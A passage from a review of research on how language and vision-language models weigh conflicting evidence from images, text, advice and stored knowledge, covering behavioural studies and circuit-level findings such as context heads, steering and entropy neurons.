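The models differed in their balance point, the relative uncertainty at which they followed each source half the time. It was near zero or above for the LLaVA models but below zero for the Qwen models, which followed the text half the time only when it was clearly easier than the image. Counting choices alone would not have shown this difference in preference. Qwen2-VL followed images more often than Qwen2.5-VL, largely because these images were easier for it, even though Qwen2.5-VL had the stronger built-in preference for images.

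A gradual shift of this kind could occur whether the model follows the source it has higher confidence in or blends the two. In *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026) tried to distinguish between these explanations.

One experiment used 2,765 questions from three collections: DocVQA (scanned documents), VQAv2 (photographs) and RealworldQA (real-world scenes). Each question came with an image that supported one answer and a short passage that supported another. For one question about an invoice number, the scanned invoice showed 100001 and the passage gave 52479.

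Barua and colleagues then damaged the two sources independently. They blurred each image at six strengths, from none to 32 pixels, and replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the words in each passage with random words from the same collection. Combining the two kinds of damage gave 36 versions of every question. They tested four open-weight models on all of them: Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Qwen3.5-4B, Gemma3-4B and GLM-4.6V-Flash.

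They measured a model's preference in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. To avoid penalising long answers, they averaged the log-probabilities over each answer's tokens. A score of 0 means no preference, and +1 means a 73% preference for the text's answer. Replacing words in the text moved the preference towards the image, and blurring the image moved it towards the text. The change could be abrupt. On scanned documents, the mildest blur switched Qwen3.5-4B from the image's answer to the text's, probably because even slight blur makes small print illegible.

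### A rule with two fixed weights

To explain these shifts, Barua and colleagues measured three more scores for the same pair of answers. The score with only the question, $\pi_0$, is the model's prior preference. They also measured the score with the question and the passage, and the score with the question and the image. Subtracting the prior from each gives the evidence from the text, $e_T$, and the evidence from the image, $e_V$. Their rule predicts the score with everything present:

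$$s = \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V + \pi_0$$

If the text and the image are independent evidence about the answer, Bayes' rule adds their log-odds with both weights equal to 1. The weights $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ can differ from 1 to account for a model that consistently gives one kind of input too much or too little influence. Each model has one pair of weights per collection of questions, and the pair stays the same however badly the inputs are damaged.

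The bridge example shows that fixed weights can still produce sensible choices, because the size of each source's log-odds term already reflects its reliability. A stored date that is right 95% of the time has log-odds of 2.94, and a scanned page that is right 60% of the time has log-odds of 0.41. When they disagree, the difference is 2.54, which converts to a 93% probability that the stored date is right, the same figure as before.

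Barua and colleagues fitted the weights using only the 11 versions in which at most one source was damaged. They then predicted the preferences for new questions in the 25 versions in which both sources were damaged. The table gives R², which measures how closely the predictions matched the observed scores. An R² of 1 is a perfect match.

| Rule | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen3.5-4B | Gemma3-4B | GLM-4.6V-Flash |
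|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the surer source | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Add the evidence, both weights 1 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Add the evidence, two fitted weights | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |
| Two fitted weights plus an interaction | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The rule of following the surer source predicted the models' preferences worst, which is good evidence that the models blend the two sources. The interaction in the last row lets the weight of the passage depend on how strongly the image favours an answer, but it improved R² by 0.001 at most. This is surprising in a transformer, where any layer can mix the two inputs. A random forest, a much more flexible method, also improved R² by no more than 0.015 when Barua and colleagues fitted both methods to the whole grid.

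A second grid tested whether the weights depended on the type of damage. It used blacked-out pixels instead of blurring, and vaguer passages instead of scrambled ones. One passage originally described a skier whose skis clearly showed the brand name "Rossignol". After five rewrites, it described a skier speeding down a slope and mentioned no brand. The weights from the first grid predicted preferences in the second about as well as newly fitted weights did, with R² within 0.021 for every model. Three larger models, with 7 to 12 billion parameters, gave similar results.

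### Shifting preferences with fixed weights

The rule separates the strength of the passage's evidence from the weight the model gives to text, either of which can lead the model to follow the text. For Qwen3.5-4B with undamaged inputs, these two factors have opposite effects.

| Qwen3.5-4B | DocVQA | VQAv2 | RealworldQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text evidence ÷ image evidence | 1.44 | 2.03 | 2.88 |
| Text weight ÷ image weight | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.68 |
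| Text contribution ÷ image contribution | 0.95 | 1.14 | 1.94 |

The last row is the product of the first two. The model gives images more weight in all three collections, yet on RealworldQA the text contributes almost twice as much to its preference. Earlier researchers described some vision-language models as having "blind faith in text". Barua and colleagues' simpler explanation is that a model can read the answer directly in a passage but has to interpret an image. The text evidence was 1.4 to 3.8 times as strong as the image evidence for every model in every collection.

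The same arithmetic shows how damaging the evidence affects the model's choices. On RealworldQA, the average text evidence for Qwen3.5-4B is 4.77, the average image evidence is −1.65 and the average prior is −0.10. With weights of 0.477 for text and 0.707 for images, the score is 2.27 − 1.17 − 0.10 = 1.00, a 73% preference for the text. If noise halves the text evidence, the score drops to −0.13 and the preference for the text falls to 47%. Under the rule, both weights stay the same and the passage provides less evidence, though an observer who saw only the choices might conclude that the model had noticed the poor passage and lowered its weight.

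This still fits the definition of reliability weighting, since a damaged passage counts for less. But it doesn't require the model to assess the passage's quality. Replacing 40% of the words with noise removes a one-word answer from about 40% of the passages, so a model that looked for the answer and ignored the garbled words around it would shift towards the image too. The text evidence $e_T$ includes both the lost information and any discounting of garbled writing, so the good fit doesn't show how much each contributes. A better test would garble everything except the answer, as in the scanned guidebook.

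Barua and colleagues also treat neither answer as correct, so their experiment measures which source has more influence but can't establish whether a model chooses the answer that is more likely to be true. The score also doesn't exactly match what a user would see. When the models reasoned first and then picked from two options, their choices agreed with the score in 75 to 82% of cases, excluding choices that changed with the order of the options.

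### Estimating lengths and distances

When a task has a right answer, researchers can compare a model's weighting of the evidence with the best possible weighting. *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs* (Ma, Wang and Fountas, 2025) introduces BayesBench, a set of four such tasks. Nine models, including GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama-4 Maverick, estimated the position of a marker on a line, the ratio between two lines, the straight-line distance between the ends of a winding path, and the duration of a conversation from its transcript. The first three tasks came as text, an image, or both.

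Each model also saw its earlier trials, which gave it a reason to expect some values more than others. Ma and colleagues described its estimates as a weighted average of the current stimulus $x$ and a prior expectation $\mu_p$:

$$\mu = (1 - w_{\text{prior}})\,x + w_{\text{prior}}\,\mu_p$$

Suppose the true ratio is 0.8 and the expected ratio is 0.5. With a weight of 0.2 on the prior, the estimate is 0.74. If blur makes the image less precise, the prior should count for more, and raising its weight to 0.4 would lower the estimate to 0.68.

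The researchers made five changes that should each raise the prior weight: warning the model that the observations were noisy, giving it the range of earlier values, applying constant blur, applying blur that grew from trial to trial, and showing it a longer history. A model gained a point if its prior weight rose or stayed the same and lost a point if it fell. It scored zero if the weight exceeded 0.9, because its answers then barely depended on the stimulus. Over three tasks, the total can range from −15 to 15. GPT-5 Mini scored 11.9, Llama-4 Maverick 10.9, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 0.7.

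More accurate models generally scored higher, but the test records only the direction of a change, so a tiny shift counts as much as the ideal one. Ernst and Banks, by contrast, predicted how far each weight should move.

A second part of BayesBench tests how much models shift their weighting, as well as the direction. Ma and colleagues compared each model's error when it had both text and image with the error from combining its separate text and image estimates by inverse variance. GPT-5 Mini did poorly despite its high score for direction. On the path task, its error was 0.01 with text and 0.2 with images, on a scale where 1 is the error from always guessing the middle of the range. If these errors are independent and centre on zero, the text estimate is 400 times as precise, and the image should receive about 0.25% of the weight. But the image still affected the model's answers when it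 had both.

Part of the contrast comes from how GPT-5 Mini reads text. Ma and colleagues told the models to answer without reasoning, but users can only reduce GPT-5 Mini's reasoning, not turn it off, and they attribute its near-perfect text results to the reasoning that remained. With one source this accurate, giving any weight to a mediocre one was especially harmful to accuracy. In the task with two lines, where the sources were closer in accuracy, many models did give less weight to an image when it was blurred.

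Llama-4 Maverick had lower errors than the inverse-variance combination, which is possible because that rule is the best only among linear, unbiased combinations. A random forest also reproduced the model's combined estimates from its separate ones better than any linear rule did, so the model probably combines the inputs non-linearly. The additive rule that fits choices between conflicting answers may therefore not apply to numerical estimates.

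Ma and colleagues also gave some models a deliberately wrong range for the earlier values. The models' estimates moved towards the false range, which generally increased their errors. Unlike a blurred image, a false statement may show no visible sign that it is unreliable.

### Advice with a stated accuracy

A prompt can also state how reliable a source is. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, used this to study how models weigh advice against their own first answer. Their main model, Gemma 3 12B, chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. A second prompt then gave it an answer attributed to another language model, with a stated accuracy from 50 to 100%. This advisor was fictional, so the experimenters could set both freely.

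The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it or was blank. The second prompt either showed the model its first answer or replaced it with "xx". A person would remember the hidden answer, but a language model has access only to its prompt, so hiding the answer removes it completely. Kumaran and colleagues had already recorded the model's confidence in that answer from its token probabilities, rescaled to match its accuracy more closely.

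Gemma changed its mind more often when the opposing advisor was supposedly more accurate, and less often when it had been more confident at first. It therefore responded to the reliability of both sources. To see whether it responded by the right amount, let $p$ be its confidence in its first answer and $a$ the advisor's accuracy. If their errors are independent, the probability that the first answer is right after opposing advice is:

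$$\frac{p(1-a)}{p(1-a) + (1-p)\,a}$$

With $p$ = 0.8 and $a$ = 0.7, this is 0.24/0.38, or about 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only if $p$ is lower than $a$. This holds even if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, because shared mistakes reduce the probability of both kinds of disagreement equally. When its first answer was hidden, Gemma switched far too readily:

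| Stated accuracy of the opposing advisor | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence below which it should switch | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Confidence below which it usually switched | 77% | 92% | 96% |

The advisor in the first column is 50% accurate, which is no better than chance when there are two options. The prompt included this accuracy, yet Gemma usually abandoned answers in which it had 70% confidence. On average, opposing advice changed its confidence 2.58 times as much as the formula allows, while supporting advice changed it 1.095 times as much, which is close to the correct amount.

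Showing Gemma its own answer had the opposite effect. It changed its answer in 13.1% of trials when the answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice opposed its answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the city.

Simple copying doesn't explain this effect. In another experiment, Gemma was asked which of two numbers was even, and the experimenters replaced its right answer with the wrong one. Gemma then changed the displayed answer in 74.5% of trials, compared with 8.8% when the displayed answer was its own. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the first answer to a different language model. Gemma changed that answer in 33.2% of trials when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Gemma therefore gave the same answer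 to the same question more weight when it was presented as Gemma's own. This is context weighting, but authorship alone didn't make the answer more likely to be right.

Kumaran and colleagues also found the preference for a visible first answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview. GPT-4o overweighted opposing advice too, but the researchers couldn't test this in o1-preview because its token probabilities were unavailable. They suggest that training on human ratings may make models too deferential. But deference alone would also lead a model to overweight agreeing advice, and Gemma barely did.

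More recent models also vary in how they respond to a stated accuracy. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions along with a wrong answer from a source that the prompt described as right 20, 50 or 90% of the time. Gemma's measured susceptibility to the wrong answer rose from 1.3% to 8.8% and then 58.6% as the stated accuracy increased. Claude's was 2.6% and 2.1% for the two weaker sources and 20.3% for the strongest. GPT-5.4's changed comparatively little, and Qwen3-32B followed weak and strong sources at similar rates.

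These figures don't show which models have better judgement. A model that is 70% sure of an answer has good reason to defer to a source that is right 90% of the time, even if the experimenters arranged for the source to be wrong in that case. A model that doesn't respond to the reliability figure might have good reasons for its confidence, or it might not be using the information at all. *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), which tests how models handle conflicting evidence, similarly warns that greater sensitivity to a cue doesn't necessarily mean better decisions.

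*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single accuracy figure for a source is enough to determine how much weight its answer deserves only in special cases. One condition is that the source's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Suppose a question has four options and a source is right 70% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly, it gives each wrong answer 10% of the time, so its choosing B multiplies the odds of B against any other option by 0.7/0.1, or 7. But if B is a common misconception that attracts all the source's mistakes, the factor is only 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3.

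Models seem to have trouble with this case. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports that an answer is more persuasive when the model already leans towards it, and that a model's characteristic errors are especially likely to spread when an outside source repeats them. Outside evidence helped on problems a model struggled with and did harm on problems it could already solve. Sometimes a model checked a proposed answer and explicitly rejected it, yet the proposal still determined its final answer, which in Nelson and Narens's terms is monitoring without control.

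### Fluent passages that are false

Weighting evidence by reliability is hardest when a passage is well written but wrong. In the opening example of *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026), Qwen2.5-7B was asked who was president of the United States and answered Joe Biden, which was right when its training data was collected. After a prompt that said "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it gave that invented name instead, with higher raw scores for the tokens than in its first answer.

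The main experiment used questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, two collections that supply a factual passage for each question. GPT-4.1 mini wrote plausible but misleading passages for 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions. Fanar1-9b, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B answered each question 15 times with no passage, 15 times with the correct one and 15 times with the misleading one. Most answers became consistently right with the correct passage and consistently wrong with the misleading one.

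Zhou and colleagues then looked at the models' uncertainty on the questions where a passage had reversed the result. They calculated it from the logits, the raw scores that softmax turns into probabilities. If $a_1, \dots, a_K$ are the $K$ highest logits for a token, the uncertainty is:

$$EU = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k+1)}$$

Higher logits count as more evidence and give a lower uncertainty score. When a correct passage turned wrong answers into right ones, uncertainty fell, as it should. When a misleading passage turned right answers into wrong ones, the scores of all three models became more concentrated at low values, most strongly in Gemma3-12B, although a model that registered the conflict with its stored knowledge should have become less certain. The uncertainty of a fourth model, gpt-oss-20B, stayed fairly steady when it was misled, with no clear rise.

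Low uncertainty here seems to indicate that the passage contains a clear answer, whether or not the answer is true. The instructions made this more likely because they told the models to answer only with facts from the sources. A model that followed them could have low uncertainty whether or not it would have trusted the passage if it were free to ignore it. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using uncertainty to detect false documents than against the models' ability to discount them.

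$EU$ is an imperfect measure because adding the same positive number to every logit lowers it without changing any token probability. Zhou and colleagues also averaged only the lowest values in each response, so a few very uncertain words could go unnoticed.

Probes trained on the models' activations to predict whether an answer was right were more successful. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the best probe for Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.59 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. The gap was much smaller on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, at 0.81 against 0.77. The models answered from their own knowledge in these comparisons, so the results do not show whether a probe could detect the confident errors that a misleading passage produces.

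## Circuits that choose between context and stored knowledge

To find which parts of a network let a passage change the model's answer, researchers mostly study knowledge conflicts. Measuring how much the answer changes doesn't identify those parts, but in a knowledge conflict researchers know both the passage's answer and the model's stored answer in advance, so they can trace each one through the layers.

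### Tracing two answers

A typical prompt, introduced by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick in 2023, states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland. A model can answer London from the prompt or Warsaw from its stored knowledge. Researchers first need to check that it answers Warsaw without the false sentence. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, repeated the experiment on 31 models and six kinds of fact. Several smaller models could not name any book's author even without a conflict. These models nearly always gave the false author from the prompt, but they had no stored answer to choose instead.

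The next step is to attribute the output to parts of the network. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the residual stream into logits. Multiplying one head's output by this matrix gives an estimate of how much the head directly changes each answer's logit. If a head adds 1.5 to the logit for London and 0.3 to the logit for Warsaw, the difference of 1.2 multiplies the odds of London over Warsaw by about 3.3. The estimate ignores any effect the head's output has through later layers.

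Attribution only suggests which parts matter, so the last step is a causal intervention, such as patching or ablation. Patching copies an activation from one run into another, as in the test with the clean and garbled pages. Ablation replaces a head's output with zero or with its average over many prompts.

### Attention for the context, feed-forward layers for memory

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, followed these steps in two vision-language models, LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B. They paired pictures of absurd scenes with unfinished sentences, such as a wolf howling at the sun with "The wolf is howling at the". From the sentence alone, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. With the picture, "moon" dropped to 17% and "sun" rose to 26%. Across 436 examples with pictures, the model preferred the common-sense word only 27% of the time.

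Attention layers favoured the word that matched the picture. This preference grew from about layer 15 of 32 and was strongest in the last four layers. Feed-forward layers often favoured the common-sense word instead, most strongly in the final layer. This fits earlier evidence that feed-forward layers store facts and attention brings in information from the prompt.

Only a few heads, mostly in the final layers, strongly and consistently favoured one side. Ortu and colleagues picked the 20 heads that most favoured each side. At the position where the answer appears, the heads that favoured the image gave it about 60% of their attention, compared with less than 30% for the heads that favoured common sense and 22% for the average head.

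They then weakened the first group's attention to the image and strengthened the second group's attention to the text. This raised LLaVA-NeXT's rate of common-sense answers from 27% to 74%, and the opposite change lowered it to 16%. In Gemma3, the rate rose from 18% to as high as 83%. Making the same change to 100 random heads had little effect.

Weakening the heads that favour the picture did not change the models' accuracy on POPE, a test of yes-or-no questions about images, whereas removing the image reduced accuracy to chance. These heads therefore seem to matter more for handling conflicts between the picture and stored knowledge than for vision in general.

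Ortu and colleagues call the common-sense answers "factual", though the picture shows a sun, so an intervention that produces more "factual" answers makes the model worse at describing the picture. The experiment is strong evidence that these heads can determine which source the model uses, but it doesn't test whether they select the source more likely to be right.

Jin and colleagues had found a similar division in text-only models in 2024. Some late heads, which they called context heads, promoted the answer in the prompt, while memory heads promoted the stored one. Removing heads of one kind shifted the model towards the other source without any retraining. Li and colleagues complicated this picture in 2025 by finding that the most influential heads often do both jobs. If $c$ is how strongly a head promotes the context's answer and $m$ how strongly it promotes the stored one, an index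 of its role is:

$$S = \frac{c - m}{|c| + |m|}$$

A pure context head scores 1 and a pure memory head scores −1. A head with $c = 3$ and $m = 1$ scores 0.5. Li and colleagues also found that heads can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly, so a label like "context head" describes how a head behaves on a particular set of prompts and may not describe a fixed function.

Context and stored knowledge may compete in the late layers simply because that is where transformers settle on their next token, and probably not because of anything specific to reading from context. Fouilhé and colleagues applied the unembedding to the residual stream after every layer. In all the model families they tested, a clear preference for one answer appeared only in the second half of the network. *Where Knowledge Collides*, a 2026 study of conflicts between two stored facts, also traced those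 conflicts to the last layers.

### Reading and steering the choice

Activations can also reveal that a conflict exists. In *That's Deprecated!*, Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Some of their prompts gave a false capital city or Olympic champion. Others asked for Python code and stated that a function the model would normally use had been removed.

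Probes trained and tested on the same kind of task performed well, especially in later layers. When Bae and colleagues trained a probe on factual questions and tested it on code, accuracy stayed near 50% in most layers, though it reached 80.65% in the best layer of the largest model. A conflict about a capital city therefore looks mostly different inside the model from one about a Python function.

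What the probes detect is also uncertain. Bae and colleagues describe the target as the source of the model's answer, but their data combine conflicting statements with true ones, so a probe could do well by recognising a contradiction, whichever answer the model gave.

Steering the models with these probes had modest effects. Bae and colleagues added a probe's learned direction to the residual stream or subtracted it. With the probe trained on factual questions, this moved 25% of the largest model's eligible code answers towards stored knowledge and 9% towards the prompt.

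Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) achieved much larger effects with sparse autoencoders in *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering*. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites an activation vector as a combination of features, each with its own direction. It has many features, about 131,000 here, but uses only a few for any one vector. Researchers steer with a feature by adding a multiple of its direction to the residual stream.

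Earlier methods looked for features whose activity correlated with following the passage, then strengthened all of them, often more than 50 in a single layer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that some features worked better alone than the whole set did, so they strengthened each candidate separately and recorded which others became more active. They kept the features that many others activated, which left eight in Gemma-2-9B.

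They tested the method on passages where researchers had replaced the original answer, using only cases where the model had not used the replacement. Steering made Gemma-2-9B give the replacement in 79.3% of cases from one collection and 75.8% from another. The best earlier method achieved 69.5% and 43.0%, and a prompting method achieved 13.7% and 7.5%. On examples without a conflict, the steered model still gave the passage's answer at least 95% of the time. The features seem to work partly through attention, since strengthening an important one made most heads in a later layer attend more to the answer in the passage.

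In these tests, the model succeeds when it starts repeating a planted answer. Zhang, Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the model should follow retrieved evidence. The features they found control how strongly the passage influences the model, and someone outside the model decides when to increase that influence.

### Entropy neurons

A small group of neurons in the last feed-forward layer also affects how strongly a model commits to an answer. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, worked out how these entropy neurons operate. Before the unembedding, the model normalises the residual stream by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, $\sigma$. Let $x$ be the stream after subtracting the mean, $w$ the direction in which a neuron writes and $n$ its activity. With the unembedding matrix $W_U$, the logits are:

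$$W_U\,\frac{x + n w}{\sigma(x + n w)} \approx \frac{W_U\,x}{\sigma(x + n w)}$$

The approximation holds because the unembedding maps $w$ to nearly zero. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no effect on the logits. Entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions, so they hardly affect any logit directly. But they increase the stream's norm, which increases $\sigma$ and shrinks all the logits by the same factor.

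Suppose 1932 and 1923 are the only options, with logits of 4 and 2. Their probabilities are then 0.88 and 0.12. A neuron that doubles $\sigma$ halves the logits to 2 and 1, which changes the probabilities to 0.73 and 0.27. 1932 is still the more likely date, but the model's confidence in it is lower. Doubling the softmax temperature would have the same effect.

To test this account, Stolfo and colleagues held neurons at their average activity and measured how much the model's prediction error changed. They then repeated the measurement with $\sigma$ frozen. Freezing $\sigma$ made no significant difference for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small, but for six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They also found entropy neurons in several other model families, in models of up to 7 billion parameters.

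These neurons respond to copying. Stolfo and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row. During the repeat, attention heads called induction heads find the earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, so the model becomes very confident. One entropy neuron strongly moderated this confidence. Holding its activity at its average from the first 100 tokens reduced the entropy of the output by up to 70%. Disabling three induction heads brought the neuron's activity close to its earlier level, so these heads help to drive it. On ordinary text, the same neuron made correct predictions slightly worse but prevented very large errors when the model was confidently wrong.

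Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, tested whether entropy neurons also suppress copying when the context contradicts a stored fact. Their prompts state something false, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, and then repeat the sentence without its last word. They sorted the answers of five models by source (the context, stored knowledge or neither). Holding the entropy neurons at their average activity changed the source of 0.1% to 1.0% of answers, depending on the model. That is a small share, but it is larger than the share changed by 91 to 99% of randomly chosen sets of neurons.

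The table shows what percentage of answers from each starting category moved to the context, with the average for random neurons in brackets.

| Model | From neither source to context | From stored knowledge to context |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) |

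Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from context. In four of the models, ablating these neurons led to more copying from context in cases where the original answer had come from neither context nor stored knowledge. But the evidence that the neurons keep context from overriding stored knowledge is weak, because only Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B switched from stored knowledge to context more often after this ablation than after ablation of random neurons.

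This mechanism is likely to have only small effects, because the models always output the most probable token and dividing every logit by the same number can't change which logit is largest. Any change of answer must therefore come from the neurons' slight direct effects on individual logits, or from constant offsets that some models add after normalisation. This makes entropy neurons poorly suited to choosing between two answers, although they can make a model less sure of the answer it gives.

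### What instruction tuning changes

Developers first train a language model to predict text, producing a base model, and then usually tune it to follow instructions. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares the base and tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen-2.5-3B and Gemma-3-4B to investigate how instruction tuning affects the heads that resolve knowledge conflicts. The paper calls the change rewiring if a largely new set of heads takes over, and gating if the same heads remain in control with different strengths.

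They first measured each model's contextual reliance rate, the share of conflict prompts on which it gives the context's answer. The context stated the false claim either in a single sentence, such as one saying that Lionel Messi plays basketball, or in a short passage that elaborated on it.

| Contextual reliance rate | Base, sentence | Tuned, sentence | Base, passage | Tuned, passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
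| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Instruction tuning made all three models much less likely to accept a false sentence presented on its own, but they still accepted most of the passages.

To compare the circuits, Pandere and colleagues ranked the heads by how much a small change in each one's output would alter the difference between the two answers' logits. They measured the overlap between two lists as the number of heads on both divided by the number on at least one. Two top-ten lists with eight heads in common contain 12 different heads, so their overlap is 8/12, or 0.67. They decided in advance to count an overlap above 0.6 as high and one below 0.3 as low.

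The lists of important heads in the base and tuned versions had an overlap of 0.74 for Llama, 0.60 for Qwen and 0.82 for Gemma, while random lists would rarely exceed 0.05. The most important connections between components overlapped less, at 0.61, 0.39 and 0.54, but none of these figures was low enough to count as rewiring. The important heads also stayed in the upper half of the network.

Ablating the top five context heads lowered the base models' contextual reliance rate by 31 percentage points in Llama, 41 in Qwen and 83 in Gemma, while ablating five random late heads hardly changed it. The drops were smaller in the tuned models, at 10, 12 and 34 points, partly because those models followed the context less to begin with.

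This is good evidence that tuning didn't build a new circuit, but weaker evidence about what it changed instead. The average role index moved by less than 0.05 in every model, although reliance on the context fell by 41 to 50 points. Pandere and colleagues attribute the fall to a small change in the strength of the same heads, but they didn't test this by copying activations between the base and tuned versions. Some of the fall could come from other parts of the model, such as the feed-forward layers, which the ranking of heads leaves out.

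The method also required both answers to be single tokens, so that there was one clear pair of logits to compare. This excluded every question about authors and company founders. It left 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen and 870 for Gemma, most of them about athletes and their sports. The analysis of connections covered only the single-sentence form. The tuned models received plain text without the chat formatting that normally surrounds a user's message.

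This shift towards memory doesn't occur in every model family. When Fouilhé and colleagues also compared models before and after such further training, the share of stored answers fell by an average of 12.7 percentage points in the Qwen3 family and rose by an average of 20.9 in the Instruct versions of Ministral-3. It fell by 5 points in the Reasoning versions. The effect of tuning on reliance on context therefore seems to depend on how the developer does it.

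### Trustworthiness or form

Pandere and colleagues describe rejecting a short, unsupported falsehood as the calibrated response. However, every context in their study was false, so a model that distrusted all short statements would have produced the same results. As they note, such a model could reject a correct fact because the prompt stated it briefly.

Their longer passages are not clearly more credible either. The one that makes Tokyo the capital of Russia also places Russia's royal palace there. But each passage states the false answer three to five times. Stating a false capital twice instead of once was enough to make every Pythia model that Fouilhé and colleagues tested prefer it in 85 to 97% of cases. Repetition alone could explain much of the difference between the sentence and the passage.

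Other changes unrelated to truth had equally large effects. Qwen3-14B never preferred the stored capital when an ordinary question followed the false statement, but did so 95% of the time when the prompt instead ended with an unfinished sentence beginning "Of course". Inserting 128 tokens about plant cells between the false statement and the question raised Pythia-2.8B's reliance on the context from 29% to 93%, but lowered Qwen3-4B's by 28 points. Moving the false statement after the plant text, right before the question, brought Pythia-2.8B's reliance back down to 41%.

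Models respond more sensibly to the strength of their own knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues found that 17 of the 31 models chose the stored answer clearly more often for countries that people write about more, where the stored fact is more likely to be right. The effect disappeared in the two largest Qwen3 models. Similarly, the largest model that Bae and colleagues tested accepted fewer than 1% of false capitals but 77% of false Olympic champions. This is reliability weighting in the broad sense. But as in the additive rule that Barua and colleagues fitted to vision-language models, a model can choose a strongly stored answer simply because it is strong, without estimating how reliable it is.

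Bae and colleagues varied one sign of trustworthiness by attributing the false claim to an authority such as the country's president. This endorsement lowered the smallest model's acceptance of false capitals from 48% to 17%. For Olympic champions, an announcement by the head of the International Olympic Committee raised acceptance from 95% to nearly 100% in the mid-sized model and lowered it from 77% to 74% in the largest. The endorsements also changed the wording, so even a consistent effect would have been hard to interpret.

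None of these circuit studies varied how trustworthy the context was while keeping its content and form the same. Ortu and colleagues did not vary the quality of their pictures, Tighidet and colleagues used one repetitive sentence pattern, and every passage in Zhang, Sun and colleagues' main steering test contained a planted answer. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), a study of how models choose between conflicting passages, reports finding no earlier work on knowledge conflicts that considered source credibility.

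Some evidence suggests that models represent a source's credibility. *Brand-as-Memory* (2026) identifies features in vision-language models that respond to news brands, including one for Reuters and the BBC and another for tabloids. Strengthening or weakening these features raised or lowered the model's credibility judgements. The brand counted about 1.8 times as much as sourcing quality, so a respected outlet with anonymous sources and sensational language still scored as credible. But the model was asked to judge credibility, not to answer a question on which the article and its own knowledge disagreed. It is not known whether such features influence context heads.

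A direct test would keep the claim fixed and change only its source. One prompt could attribute the false claim that the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened in 1923 to the city's archive, and another could attribute it to a guidebook known for errors, alongside true claims from both. Researchers could check whether the context heads contribute less to the answer when the guidebook is the source. If they do, copying the heads' activity from the archive prompt into the guidebook prompt should move the answer back towards 1923.

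## Internal signals of confidence and what they control

A circuit can choose between two dates without containing any estimate of how likely its choice is to be right. To look for such an estimate, researchers train probes to predict from a model's activations whether its answer is right. They then have to test separately whether the model uses this information.

### What a successful probe means

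*LLM Microscope* (Liu, Jain and colleagues, 2025) recorded the activations of six models with 3 to 13 billion parameters as they answered factual questions. Classifiers trained on these activations predicted with 75 to 79% accuracy whether the models' answers to TriviaQA questions were right.

This is a modest result for some of the models, because always guessing the more common outcome would be right 57 to 74% of the time. The best classifier beat that guess by 5 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B and by more than 21 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Liu and colleagues also asked the models to rate their own answers. These ratings were hardly better than guessing for Llama 2 13B (59.9% against 59.1%), but did as well as the classifiers for Llama 3 8B, at about 78%.

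As with the probe for garbled pages, a model can contain information that it doesn't use. For example, a model needs to represent how famous a bridge is to write about it naturally, and it will usually be more accurate about famous bridges. A probe trained on thousands of labelled answers would learn this connection and predict the model's errors fairly well. But the model itself might never use a bridge's obscurity to lower its confidence in an answer.

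### First-order and second-order confidence

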